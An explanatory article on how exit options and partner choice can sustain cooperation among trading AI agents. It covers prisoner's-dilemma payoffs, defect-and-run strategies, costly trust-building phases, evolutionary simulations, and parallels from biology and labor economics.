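# Partner Choice and Exit Options as Enforcement Among AI Agents

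## What is enforcement by partner choice?

In enforcement by partner choice, parties keep agreements because each is free to choose its partners and to drop them. A cheated party takes its business elsewhere, without anyone fining the cheat or ordering it to make good. The prospect of losing business gives each side a reason to comply. Biologists and economists developed the idea for animals, plants, customers and workers. It is now also relevant to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision and increasingly buy, sell and delegate work among themselves.

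Suppose agent A is preparing a market report and hires agent B to check a table of supplier records. A has to pay before it can judge the work, and it finds out whether B checked the records carefully only later, when it uses the table. B also takes a risk, because A pays in computing credits and B can't tell whether they are valid until it tries to spend them. Careful checking costs B 1 and is worth 3 to A. Valid credits cost A 1, because it has more than it can use, and are worth 3 to B.

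To cooperate, in this example, is to pay a cost c = 1 that gives the other side a benefit b = 3. To defect is to save the cost. That leaves four possible results:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A sends good credits, B earns 2 by doing the work and 3 by skipping it. If A sends worthless credits, B earns −1 by doing the work and 0 by skipping it. B therefore gains 1 by skipping the work either way, and A likewise gains 1 by sending worthless credits. Two strangers who will never meet again both defect and get 0, although each could have had 2. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, because breaking a promise carries no penalty in the table.

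Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is its Nash equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing its move alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to psychologists.

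Most hiring is less symmetric than the game in the table. Once a client has paid in sound money, only the contractor still has a choice to make. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Its core, according to *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016), is that an employer decides who gets the job but has limited power over what that party does afterwards. The symmetric game keeps the arithmetic simple, and B's temptation is the same in both versions.

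### Ways out of the dilemma

A central authority could change the payoffs. If a marketplace operator fined every defector 2, cheating a cooperative partner would bring 1 instead of 3, and honest work would be the better choice. An operator that caught only one defection in four would need a fine above 4 to have the same effect. It would also have to know what A had ordered, decide whether B was careless or the records were already a mess, and collect the money. Hammerstein and Noë point out that conventional economics assumes contracts that cover everything and cost nothing to enforce. Animals and plants have no police or judges, so trade among them has to be self-stabilising, meaning that keeping to the terms must already be in each party's interest.

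For AI agents, "without central oversight" similarly means that no authority assigns partners, judges conduct or imposes penalties. Agents may still share a message network, a payment system or a public page where they post remarks about one another. If the page's operator starts removing agents for bad work, the operator is exercising central oversight. A search ranking that determines which agents meet is a borderline case because it comes close to assigning partners.

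Partner control needs no authority, because A disciplines B from inside the relationship. A stays with B and answers shoddy work with worthless credits next time. The best-known rule for partner control is Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. According to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022), the early models of reciprocity paired agents at random, had them interact repeatedly and gave them no way to leave, which favoured rules based on sanctions. In the running example, B gains 1 by cheating today but gives up 2 in every later round if A then defects for good.

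The deterrent is stronger when a pair can expect more future rounds together. That number depends on the continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that a pair whose members both want to stay is still together next round. Such a pair may still be separated if a user cancels the project or a developer retires one of the agents. A willing pair can expect ten rounds in total when δ = 0.9, but only two when δ = 0.5.

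Researchers dispute how much cooperation in nature depends on partner control. Hammerstein and Noë note that convincing animal examples remain scarce after almost half a century of research, and that later work cast doubt on famous ones such as food sharing among vampire bats. They helped found the rival approach and may be inclined to favor it, but they grant that some more promising cases have turned up recently.

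Partner choice is the decision about whom to deal with, including whether to stay with a current partner or leave. For example, agent A may stop buying from agent B and look for another seller. This requires an exit option, which is the ability to end the relationship unilaterally and search for another partner. After leaving, A joins the matching pool, the group of agents without a partner from which new pairs form. A's outside option is what it can expect to earn after leaving.

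The outside option depends on who else is in the pool and how the agent plans to treat them. Suppose half the pool cooperates. On its first deal, a newcomer has an equal chance of earning 2 or −1 if it cooperates, an average of 0.5, and 3 or 0 if it defects, an average of 1.5. An honest agent earning 2 a round with a good partner therefore has a lot to lose by starting again, while a cheat has less to lose. In a pool full of cooperators, with a new partner always available, a cheat would earn 3 every round, compared with the honest agent's 2. Cheating a new partner, leaving before it can retaliate, and doing the same to the next is called defect-and-run.

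Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, concluded from earlier models that partner switching lets a victim replace a cheat but also lets the cheat escape its victim. A victim's exit deters cheating only where the cheat loses enough by starting over with a new partner.

### Leaving as a sanction

Hammerstein and Noë argue that partner choice extends partner control and does not replace it, although much of the literature sets the two against each other. They reason that being left affects the deserted partner in much the same way as being defected against. The running example partly supports this. Whether A stays and defects or leaves, B loses the 2 a round that an honest relationship would have brought, at least until B finds a new partner.

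If A stays to retaliate against a defector, it earns 0 a round, while leaving may lead to a partner worth 2. An agent can therefore punish a defector by leaving, even if it has no wish to punish, and it sacrifices nothing by doing so. This makes exit more plausible among self-interested traders than sanctions that require a sacrifice from the punisher.

People seem to treat punishing and leaving as different acts. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, had one player, the Roller, divide $4 by picking one of two dice to roll. The selfish die gave the Roller everything two times in three and an even split otherwise. The fair die had the opposite odds, so a Roller who picked it could still end up with all the money. Of 31 partners who could add to or subtract from the Roller's earnings, 14 took account of the choice of die and 14 of the result. Of 31 who could instead keep the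 Roller or switch to another, 24 took account of the choice and only 8 of the result.

Martin and Cushman's explanation is that punishment teaches a lesson, which can be useful even after an accident, whereas the decision to leave depends on how the partner is likely to act next, which intentions predict better than luck does. The comparison is imperfect because the punishers played one round and the leavers two. In a pilot where punishers did face a second round with the same Roller, they mostly neither punished nor rewarded, and told the experimenters that they feared retaliation. This fear is also a practical weakness of partner control, because someone who punishes a partner and stays must keep dealing with that partner.

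### Where the idea comes from

The term "exit" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how customers and members respond when a firm or an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people less likely to leave, which gives voice time to work. Voice resembles partner control because both operate within the relationship, but a complaint, unlike a bare defection, includes an explanation. Exit explains the least, because the firm sees its sales fall and has to guess why.

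In biology, Bull and Rice's *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation* (1991) separated two mechanisms that earlier writers had treated as one. In what they called partner fidelity, the same individuals interact repeatedly and penalise each other's lapses. In partner choice, individuals interact only once, but one side can reward cooperative partners and withhold the reward from others. They offered figs and fig wasps as a possible example.

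A female wasp crawls into a fig, spreads pollen from the fig where she was born, and lays eggs in some of the flowers. Her larvae feed on the fig's tissue and leave as adults, carrying pollen with them. A wasp could save effort by laying eggs without bringing pollen. The tree has no later encounter with her in which to retaliate, but it can drop the unpollinated fig, which kills her offspring inside. *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism* (Jandér and Herre, 2010) reports field experiments on six pairs of tree and wasp species, and *Punishment important in plant-pollinator relationship* (2010), a news report on the work, describes this sanction.

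Not all fig species drop more fruit when wasps cheat. *Fig abscission as a defense mechanism of Ficus trees against parasitism* (Lin, Di Giusto and Bain, 2025) cites *Ficus microcarpa* as an exception. In the paper's own experiment on another species in Taipei, all nine figs that held parasitic wasps but no pollinator fell, compared with one of nine that had a pollinator and no parasites. Because the parasites were not cheating pollinators, the result shows how the tree treats unpollinated figs but is little evidence of how it treats cheats. Lin and colleagues also found that the tree invests most in a fig after pollination, so dropping one early saves resources.

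Sanctions against bad partners may have begun as a by-product of saving resources. Hammerstein and Noë discuss yucca plants, which abort flowers into which a moth has laid too many eggs. The first yuccas to do this could not have benefited from better-behaved moths, because moths had not yet evolved in response. Hammerstein and Noë suggest that the plants more likely already had a general habit of cutting off damaged flowers, which also disciplined the moths. A buying agent that drops suppliers only to protect its own budget could discipline them in the same accidental way. However, aborting a flower kills the moth's brood, while a software agent that loses a client returns to the matching pool, perhaps within seconds.

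Noë and Hammerstein's biological market theory extended the analysis from one relationship to all the available partners. They illustrated it with an invented snake that guards a nest in the desert and an invented bird that shares the nest and shades the eggs with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird can lay six eggs in a guarded nest, but growing a short tail reduces that to five and growing a long one reduces it to three. If only one bird applies, the snake does better to accept it whatever its tail length, so the bird grows a short tail.

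When there are two applicants, the snake chooses the bird with the longer tail, and the contest between the birds becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two short-tailed birds have an even chance of getting the nest and average 2 each. A long-tailed bird facing a short-tailed one gets 3, and its rival gets −1. Two long-tailed birds average 0 each. These are the payoffs of the running example, but here a bird "defects" on its rival by offering the snake more. The chooser benefits from this competition, even though it hurts the competitors.

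The effect of partner choice depends on how many competitors there are and how easily the chooser can compare them. In Noë and Hammerstein's formal model, suppliers make a high effort when comparison is easy and the surplus of suppliers is large enough. When comparison is difficult, a second outcome is also stable, in which choosers accept any supplier and suppliers make little effort.

The 1994 model deliberately excludes cheating. A tail is visible before the deal and cannot shrink after it. Agent A, however, can observe B's diligence only after payment, so it can compare suppliers in advance only if it knows something about their past.

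### Exit with and without reputation

Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches agents who did not witness it. In exit without information, only A knows why it left B, so B loses one client. In exit with reputation, other agents find out and avoid B too.

B's incentives depend heavily on whether clients share information. B can earn 40 by working honestly for twenty cooperative clients, one after another. If the clients don't talk to each other, B can cheat them all and earn 3 × 20 = 60 instead. If they all hear about the cheating after the first deal, B earns 3 and has no clients left.

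*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) shows how partner choice can sustain cooperation when agents know about each other's past behavior. It compares partner choice with image scoring, a scheme in which agents carry a public score that rises when they help and falls when they refuse. Under image scoring alone, an agent that refuses to help a known defector damages its own score. Partner choice lets the agent avoid the defector and help somebody else, so help goes almost entirely to those who have given it. In Roberts's model, this kept cooperation high even in the smallest groups.

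*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) presents a model in which partner choice usually increased the help that others could see and reduced the help that they could not. Agents who can easily find a new partner have less at stake in their current one, so they replace a partner in trouble when they might otherwise have sacrificed something to help it. Agents in the model give unobserved help because they need their partner to stay around. That is not quite B's reason for checking a table properly, so the finding applies only loosely here. Still, it is a good reason not to attribute results to exit alone when agents could also see one another's records.

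## When does the threat of leaving make cooperation pay?

The simplest case of exit without information is a large market in which agents play the running game every round. After each round, either partner may leave. If both want to stay, outside events still separate them with probability 1 − δ. Agents whose partnership ends enter a matching pool and get a new random partner before the next round, so nobody has to wait.

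### Why cooperation can't start at once

If all agents cooperate from the first round and leave anyone who defects, an agent that plays defect-and-run earns b = 3 a round, while an honest agent earns only b − c = 2. Being left doesn't penalize the defector, because it was about to leave anyway.

With free exit, defect-and-run beats honesty even if δ is 0.99, so longer relationships don't solve the problem. Between fixed partners, the threat of permanent defection deters cheating in this game once δ reaches c/b, which is 1/3.

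In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) analysed relationships that either side can end, after which agents are matched with a random new partner who knows nothing about their past. They proved that no equilibrium exists in which every agent cooperates in the first round of a new relationship. If every agent did, an agent could cheat each new partner and leave, earning the highest payoff in the game every round, so any honest agent would gain by switching to that strategy. Tit for Tat, or any other strategy that opens by cooperating, therefore cannot be an equilibrium when every agent uses it.

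If everyone cheats and leaves, by contrast, no agent can gain by changing its behavior alone. A lone cooperator would lose 1 in every round, and each partner would leave after cheating it. The exit option therefore cannot by itself move a market out of universal defection.

Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, use the term "serial defectors" for agents that repeatedly defect on a partner and then leave. They consider the problem especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to conceal their identities more easily than people can.

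### How a costly start deters cheating

The remedy is to make the start of every relationship unattractive. Suppose new partners defect on each other for T rounds and cooperate afterwards, and each leaves as soon as the other departs from this schedule. With T = 1, A sends B worthless credits in the first round and B returns an unchecked table. Both waste that round but stay, because each has kept to the schedule.

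To find what an honest agent earns, count how many pairs are in each round of their relationship. Only outside events break up honest pairs, so when δ = 0.8 there are 80 pairs in their second round for every 100 in their first, and 64 in their third. In general, a share δ^T of all pairs has got past the first T rounds. Their members earn b − c and everyone else earns 0, which gives an average per round of

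δ^T (b − c).

A defect-and-run agent has to sit through the same T rounds before it meets a partner worth cheating. It reaches round T + 1 with probability δ^T, takes b, and leaves. Its relationships last 1 + δ + … + δ^T rounds on average, which equals (1 − δ^(T+1)) / (1 − δ). Dividing its expected takings by that length gives

δ^T · b (1 − δ) / (1 − δ^(T+1)).

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when the first average is no smaller than the second. After cancelling δ^T and rearranging, the condition is

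δ (b − c)(1 − δ^T) ≥ c (1 − δ).

Dividing both sides by 1 − δ gives (b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ c, which is easier to interpret. The right side is what a cheat gains today by not doing its part. The left side is what it loses by starting over. In each of the next T rounds, it gives up b − c if the old relationship would have survived that long, which has probability δ after one round, δ² after two, and so on.

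With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the averages per round are as follows:

| Rounds of defection at the start (T) | Honest agent | Defect-and-run agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.52 |

One wasted round is enough to make honesty the better policy. More rounds widen the gap, but everybody pays for them.

Other ways of breaking the schedule don't help a cheat. If it defects later in the cooperative period, it still gains c now and then faces T poor rounds. If it cooperates during the first T rounds, it loses by doing a favor that nobody returns. If it leaves a partner who has done nothing wrong, it only brings the poor rounds back.

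When cooperation yields a smaller gain, partners need more rounds of defection at the start. If careful work were worth only 1.5 to the other side, with c and δ unchanged, they would need four rounds. The honest average would be about 0.2, compared with 0.5 if they cooperated from the first round. Short relationships have a similar effect. With b = 3 again and δ = 0.4, two rounds are necessary and the honest average drops to 0.32. Below δ = 1/3, no number of rounds is enough. At δ = 0.99, one round of defection reduces the average only from 2 to 1.98.

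In the opening rounds, the two agents send each other junk, and trust builds because both of them stay. Economists call these rounds a trust-building phase, and Berker and Conitzer call them hazing, but neither name is quite right.

### What a new relationship may be worth

For leaving to deter a cheat, a new relationship must be worth less to it than the present one, and the analysis by Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also shows how much less. Let v be what an agent earns per round, on average, from the moment it enters the pool. Staying honest in a cooperative relationship brings b − c − v more than that in each round, for an expected 1 / (1 − δ) rounds. Cheating brings b − v more, once. Honesty is at least as good when

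v ≤ b − c/δ.

In the running example, the ceiling is 3 − 1/0.8 = 1.75. If cooperation started at once, a newcomer could expect 2, which is above the ceiling. Starting with one round of defection lowers v to 1.6. This is somewhat lower than necessary, because agents can't defect for a fraction of a round.

A payment can reach the ceiling exactly. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argued that a custom of exchanging gifts at the start of a relationship can sustain cooperation even if the gifts are useless. Suppose A and B each give the other a useless gift that costs 1.25, then cooperate. A relationship lasts five rounds on average, so the gift costs 0.25 a round and leaves each of them 1.75. A serial cheat has to buy a new gift for every victim, so it also earns 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 and gains nothing by cheating. The gift has to be worth nothing to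 the receiver, or at least much less than it costs. If gifts kept their value, each newcomer would get back as much as it gave, and starting again would cost nothing.

Anything else that lowers v has the same effect, including a wait for the next partner or a charge for leaving. Gutiérrez-Mielgo, Izquierdo Millán and Izquierdo Millán, in *Games with Costly Endogenous Separation*, find that large enough separation costs can support full cooperation.

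Bad partners in the pool can lower v too. Ghosh and Ray (1995), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, studied communities in which some members care only about the present. New partners go through a testing phase and cooperate if it succeeds. The short-sighted members make cooperation possible because the risk of meeting one makes a good partner worth keeping.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara obtained a similar effect without assuming that agents differ in character. In one of their examples, two cooperators get 55 each, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 60 while the cooperator loses 1, and two defectors get nothing. A pair has about a 0.9 probability of continuing to the next round. In equilibrium, nearly nine in ten agents in the pool cooperate from the first round. The rest defect in the first round, then leave if their partner cooperated,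 or stay and cooperate if their partner also defected. Agents average about 54 a round, compared with just under 50 if all of them defect in the first round and cooperate afterward.

That example works only because the gain from cheating is small, less than a tenth of a cooperator's payoff. In the running example, where the gain is half, the agents that wait a round earn more than those that cooperate at once, whatever the mix, so the immediate cooperators would disappear.

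*Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2025) shows that the 2009 paper's definition of stability doesn't guarantee that a population will stay near the equilibrium as more successful strategies spread. It proposes a stricter definition that does.

With that definition, Izquierdo and Izquierdo extended the theory to all symmetric two-player games. They point out that a threat to retaliate against a fixed partner lowers nobody's payoff as long as it works, because nobody has to carry it out. Where partners can leave, however, even honest newcomers must accept lower payoffs at the start of every relationship, because nobody can tell them from cheats. They prove that when δ is close enough to 1, there are stable conventions with average payoffs arbitrarily close to those of full cooperation. Other stable conventions have payoffs close to those of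 mutual defection, so a market with a free exit option could end up with either kind.

### How long should the costly phase be?

Real tasks come in different sizes, so partners can start with small ones. Berker and Conitzer give an example with three actions. If both partners defect (D), they get 4 each. If both choose C₁ they get 5 each, and if both choose C₂ they get 8 each. A player who defects gets 11 if the partner plays C₁ and 14 if the partner plays C₂.

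The schedule D, C₁, then C₂ for good is stable for patient agents. A cheat who defects on C₂ gains 6 but then loses 4 + 3 = 7 by going through the first two rounds again. Without the C₁ round the schedule fails, because a serial cheat can alternate between 4 and 14 and average 9 per round, while honest partners get 8. Repeating C₁ ten times would be safe but wasteful. Finding the safe schedule that loses the least payoff is NP-hard, meaning computationally hard in the worst case, although Berker and Conitzer's algorithms solved their test cases quickly.

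The initial loss from starting a partnership doesn't always fall equally on both sides. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) constructs a game in which mutual cooperation gives each partner 99 and cheating gives 100. One poor opening round is enough to prevent cheating, but in the round that does so with the smallest total loss, one partner gets 50 and the other gets 5. Most trade between buyers and sellers is asymmetric, so one side may have to accept more of the initial loss if the partners want to keep the total low.

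Agents that can talk to each other have a reason to skip the phase. Two new partners would both gain by agreeing to cooperate at once, as long as other pairs did not. If every pair made the same agreement, the deterrent would vanish.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara consider newcomers who recognise one another by a new signal and shorten the phase among themselves. If the shortened phase must still deter cheating, only the shortest phase that does so survives. Without signals, the outcome may be less efficient. In the learning model in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), populations tend to settle on a longer phase than they need.

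### Does the exit option raise cooperation overall?

In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated evolution and found that agents cooperated more with an exit option than without one. The earlier results might suggest the opposite, but they don't settle the question. Exit destroys every equilibrium in which cooperation starts at once, and in the equilibria that remain, agents waste time on new partners.

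Graser and colleagues represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a simple machine with several states. The current state determines whether the agent cooperates, defects or leaves, and the partner's last action determines the next state. One three-state automaton, which they call c₁, defects in the first round, cooperates from the second, and leaves if the partner then defects. After the first round, it therefore follows Out-for-Tat, which stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. With enough states, an automaton can imitate any strategy as closely as one likes, so they did not have to choose in advance which strategies would compete.

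Each population had 100 members. Strategies with higher payoffs left more copies, and a mutation introduced a different machine about once every 250 replacements. In one set of simulations the machines could only cooperate or defect, and in the other they could also leave after any round. The simulations covered more than 2,400 combinations of the benefit b, from 1 to 6, and δ, from 0.01 to 0.95, with c fixed at 1.

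Cooperation was at least as high with the exit option as without it at every combination. Averaged over all combinations, it was 42% higher, which is a relative increase, not a gain of 42 percentage points. Graser and colleagues warn against attaching any deeper meaning to that number, because it depends on their somewhat arbitrary decision to stop at b = 6. The difference would have been larger if they had stopped at 5 and a bit smaller if they had stopped at 7. Even at the most favorable combination, agents with the exit option cooperated only 78.5% of the time on average.

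The result at every combination is better evidence than the average, because it doesn't depend on where the range ends. Simulations with other mutation procedures supported the same conclusion.

### Two reasons for the increase

Part of the explanation is assortment, which means that cooperators are paired with each other more often than they would be by chance. Suppose one agent in ten plays c₁ and the rest always defect but never leave, with b = 3 and δ = 0.8. The c₁ agents leave defectors after two rounds and stay with each other for as long as outside events allow. As a result, a c₁ agent is paired with another c₁ agent about 37% of the time, while a defector is paired with a c₁ agent only 7% of the time. If nobody could leave, both figures would be 10%.

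In this kind of assortment, agents meet at random and respond only to what their current partner does, so they don't need to be good at recognizing cooperators. Graser and colleagues contrast it with cooperation among relatives, where individuals meet their own kind because they share ancestors. Here, unrelated partners have only their behavior in common.

Populations also escape from universal defection faster, which is the other part of the explanation. Cooperation in the simulations never became permanent. It repeatedly spread and broke down, so the average depended heavily on how long each spell of defection lasted.

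Without an exit option, a population escapes such a spell of defection in two steps. First, agents that open with defection but would return a partner's cooperation spread by chance. They do no worse than the others because nobody offers them cooperation to return. Then an agent that opens with cooperation can succeed among them, but only if relationships last long enough to make up for its loss in the first round.

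The exit option adds an easier route to cooperation. In a population of defectors, an agent that defects and leaves earns the same 0 as everyone else, so its strategy can also spread by chance. Once most agents leave after one round, c₁ can enter without risk. It defects in the first round, and a partner who stays for the second is almost certainly another c₁. The two then cooperate and earn 2 a round while the others earn 0. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara had used the same step to show that a population of defect-and-run agents is vulnerable. This route works even if relationships are short. In simulations with δ = 0.9 and various values of b, Graser and colleagues found that populations escaped universal defection sooner, on average, when agents could leave their partners.

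### Punishing by leaving or by defecting

Graser and colleagues also compared c₁ with a strategy they call g₁. Both defect in the first round and cooperate from the second. When a partner then defects, c₁ leaves, while g₁ stays and defects until outside events end the relationship. With b = 3 and δ = 0.8, each of them earns the following per round when it shares a population with agents that always defect and never leave:

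| Share of defectors | c₁ earns | Defectors among c₁ earn | g₁ earns | Defectors among g₁ earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| Half | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Nine in ten | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Leaving is the weaker punishment for a rare defector. A g₁ agent loses once and then holds the defector's payoff at 0 for the rest of the relationship. A c₁ agent leaves, and the defector's next partner is almost certainly another cooperator that it can cheat. The defector still earns less than the honest agents, but by only 0.27, compared with 1.12 among g₁ agents.

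This advantage of g₁ depends on the defector staying to be punished. A defector that leaves after cheating earns 1.33 among g₁ agents too. Berker and Conitzer make the general point that when both sides can leave, no punishment can be more effective than leaving the partner, because a partner facing anything worse would itself leave. Partner control is therefore stronger against agents that are locked in, for example by a long contract or a lack of alternatives.

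Cooperators that leave (c₁) do better than those that stay and defect (g₁) when defectors are common. When nine in ten agents are defectors, g₁ agents earn less than the defectors and would die out, while c₁ agents earn more than three times as much as the defectors. c₁ agents can spread once they make up about 5% of the population, compared with 12.5% for g₁ agents. Leaving succeeds because cooperators spend more of their time with one another. It does not hurt defectors more, since they earn more among c₁ agents than among g₁ agents in every row of the table.

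When both strategies are present, which one does better depends on who is in the pool. A g₁ agent that stays with a defector earns 0 a round. A c₁ agent leaves for a new partner and loses c again in the second round if that partner also defects. Staying is better only when defectors are so common that a replacement is likely to be no better. Graser and colleagues prove that, whatever the values of b and δ, this happens only where defectors already do better than both kinds of cooperator. So in any population moving toward cooperation, agents that leave do better than agents that stay and defect.

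Under both kinds of punishment, nobody has to punish in a population where everyone cooperates after the first round, so agents that have lost the ability to punish earn as much as the rest. These agents can spread by chance, which lets defectors invade. c₁ and g₁ are equally vulnerable if mutations are so rare that the population settles before each new one arrives. But if defectors appear while some agents can still punish, assortment helps c₁ remove the defectors, along with more of the non-punishing agents than g₁ removes, so cooperation lasts longer under c₁.

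### What the model assumes

Agents in this model never make mistakes. A c₁ agent leaves after a single defection, and it treats a failed payment or a corrupted file the same as deliberate fraud. If one in twenty actions on each side failed by accident, a pair with δ = 0.8 would have about a 72% chance of surviving each round, and the expected length of an honest relationship would fall from five rounds to about 3.6. Each unnecessary separation also leads to another poor start. Graser and colleagues cite other work implying that vanishingly small error rates barely affect which strategies evolve, but this is little reassurance for agents that work with unreliable tools.

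Graser and colleagues also left reputation out of the model to isolate the effect of leaving. They expect that some flow of information between agents would make cooperation more rewarding and partner choice more effective.

Finally, rematching is random and immediate, and each agent has exactly one partner at a time. An agent that could keep several partners would have more to gain from a good record with all of them, and a cheat might end up with none. In a market where most agents already know whom they want to deal with, the matching pool would contain few good partners, so honest agents and cheats would both lose more by leaving.

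## Do better outside options strengthen or weaken cooperation?

When every agent has a better outside option, a victim can leave a cheat without losing much, but the cheat also loses less when its partner leaves, because it can find a new one just as easily. A good outside option also gives an agent bargaining power, because a partner that wants to keep it has to offer more than the agent could get elsewhere.

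### Waiting for a new partner

In the running example, partners who could be replaced at once needed a round of mutual defection to make honesty pay. Suppose instead that new partners cooperate from the first round, but an agent whose relationship ends waits k rounds for another and earns nothing in the meantime. With δ = 0.8, an honest relationship lasts five rounds on average and brings each partner 10. An honest agent therefore earns 10 in every 5 + k rounds, while a defect-and-run agent earns 3 in every 1 + k rounds. Honesty pays at least as well when

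10 / (5 + k) ≥ 3 / (1 + k),

so k must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71. Since k can be an average, it is enough if five in seven separations lead to a one-round wait.

An agent may also have some income while it waits, perhaps from small jobs for its own user. If it earns w in each waiting round and k = 1, the honest average is (10 + w)/6 and the cheat's is (3 + w)/2. Cooperation then fails once w exceeds 0.5. Longer waits leave room for more income:

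| Wait in rounds (k) | Honest agent, w = 0 | Defect-and-run agent, w = 0 | Highest w at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.63 |

However long the wait, w has to stay below 1.75, the most that a fresh start may be worth in this game.

Long waits also discourage victims from leaving. Suppose B does only part of the job, so that its work is worth 2 to A instead of 3 and A's gain falls from 2 a round to 1. If other sellers do the full job and the wait is one round, starting again brings A 1.67 a round, and it should leave. If the wait is ten rounds, starting again brings only 0.67, and A does better to stay with B. A wait long enough to stop outright fraud may therefore protect sellers who do sloppy work.

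These figures apply when A always notices a skipped check. If A notices only half the time, a cheat keeps each victim longer, and the necessary wait rises from 0.71 to 1.67 rounds. If A notices one time in four, it rises to five rounds. If A notices less than one time in eight, no wait is long enough, because a cheat then takes more than 10 from the average victim in less time than an honest relationship lasts.

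### Unemployment as a penalty

In labor markets, unemployment is the wait for a new partner. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) uses this wait to explain why wages don't fall until everyone has a job. Employers in the model can't watch workers all the time. A worker who shirks saves effort but risks dismissal, and loses nothing by being dismissed if another job at the same wage is immediately available.

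A firm could make its jobs worth keeping by paying more than other firms. But all firms have the same reason to raise wages, and the advantage disappears when they do. Higher wages also lead firms to hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly for workers again.

With some letters changed to avoid a clash with b and w above, their condition for workers not to shirk is

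wage ≥ z + e + (e/q)(s/u + r).

Here z is the unemployment benefit, e is the cost of effort, q is the rate at which firms catch shirkers, s is the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than shirking, u is the unemployment rate, and r is the rate at which workers discount the future. Suppose effort costs 10 a year, there is no unemployment benefit, firms take a year on average to catch a shirker (q = 1), s = 0.2 and r = 0.05. The wage must then be at least 30.5 if unemployment is 10%, 50.5 if it is 5%, and 210.5 if it is 1%. The required wage rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero.

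Benefits have the same effect as w in the waiting example, since each extra unit of z raises the necessary wage by one. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that benefits increase unemployment even if unemployed people search just as hard. They still find cases where a government should provide unemployment insurance. They also favor a small tax on turnover, because frequent job changes create vacancies, which make dismissal less frightening. In a market of AI agents, a fee on every new partnership could similarly reduce turnover and make losing a partner a stronger deterrent.

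All workers in the model are identical, so a new employer learns nothing bad about a worker from the dismissal. The dismissed worker therefore loses only time and income, as in exit without reputation.

### When a formal contract is the fallback

An agent that leaves an informal relationship may still be able to use formal contracts. Suppose an escrow service holds A's payment and releases it if B's table passes an automatic test. The test catches missing rows but not careless checking by B, so this arrangement works only for simple jobs. Strangers can do such jobs for each other without trust, and an agent can take them while it waits for a regular partner.

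If the escrow jobs bring 0.6 a round and the wait is one round, w is above the limit of 0.5. Cheating now earns slightly more than honesty (1.80 against 1.77), and informal cooperation breaks down. Unless the agents find another deterrent, they can only take escrow jobs and earn 0.6 a round.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analysed this problem for employers. Their firm can pay a formal bonus for something a court can verify, such as sales, and an informal bonus for the worker's overall contribution, which both sides can see but neither can prove. Here the firm is the one with a reason to cheat, by withholding the informal bonus after good work. If it does, the worker never again relies on such a promise but will still accept a formal contract. The firm keeps its word when

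(profit per period with both bonuses − profit with the formal bonus alone) / r ≥ informal bonus,

where r is the firm's discount rate. A more accurate formal measure raises the profit from the formal bonus alone, so the firm has less to lose by breaking its promise. If the measure is nearly perfect, no informal bonus is credible.

A better measure can lower the firm's profit overall. Baker and colleagues express a measure's distortion as a variance, which is zero for a perfect measure. With the parameters from one of their illustrations, their formulas give the firm a profit of about 0.059 per period when the distortion is 3.17. If the distortion falls to 0.92, the informal bonus becomes impossible and profit falls to about 0.023. Profit recovers fully only when the distortion is below about 0.06.

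The effect reverses if the formal contract would lose money on its own. A firm that breaks its promise then has to shut down, even if the measure is somewhat better. But the better measure makes the continuing relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger informal bonus. A crude automatic test might similarly help A and B if it improved their usual trade but was too weak to support trade between strangers.

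### Unequal options and the division of gains

Since a fresh start may be worth at most 1.75, an honest agent must earn at least 0.25 a round more with its present partner than it would by starting again. When partners have different outside options, each needs this premium.

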